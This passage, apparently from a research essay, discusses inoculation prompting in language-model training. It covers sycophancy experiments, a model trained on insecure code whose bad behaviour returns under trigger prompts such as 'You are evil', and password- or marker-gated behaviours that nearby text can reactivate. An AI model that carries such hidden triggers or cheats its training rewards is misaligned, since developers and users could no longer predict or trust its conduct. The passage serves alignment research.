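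The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, a model learned from examples in which the user's answer was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own outputs.

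Hart's distinction between ordinary cricket and scorer's discretion helps explain inoculation prompting. A cricketer who learns to please the scorer under scorer's discretion has broken no rule, and needn't conclude that ordinary cricket allows the same thing. But he has to know which game he is playing, and inoculated models sometimes repeat the trained behavior under other instructions. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a special instruction, but "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behavior, and "You write secure code" also did to some degree.

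An inoculated model is therefore a conditional policy of the kind that worries Baum and colleagues, except that the developer has chosen the condition. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow that condition by adding a small set of clean examples, which show the model doing the task properly under a variety of prompts. This substantially reduced the bad behavior while preserving more of what the model was supposed to learn. The paper also proposes tying the behavior to a password that developers could block when the model is in use. That would work only if nothing else triggered the behavior, and in a related method that used a special marker this way, nearby text could reactivate what the marker was meant to contain.
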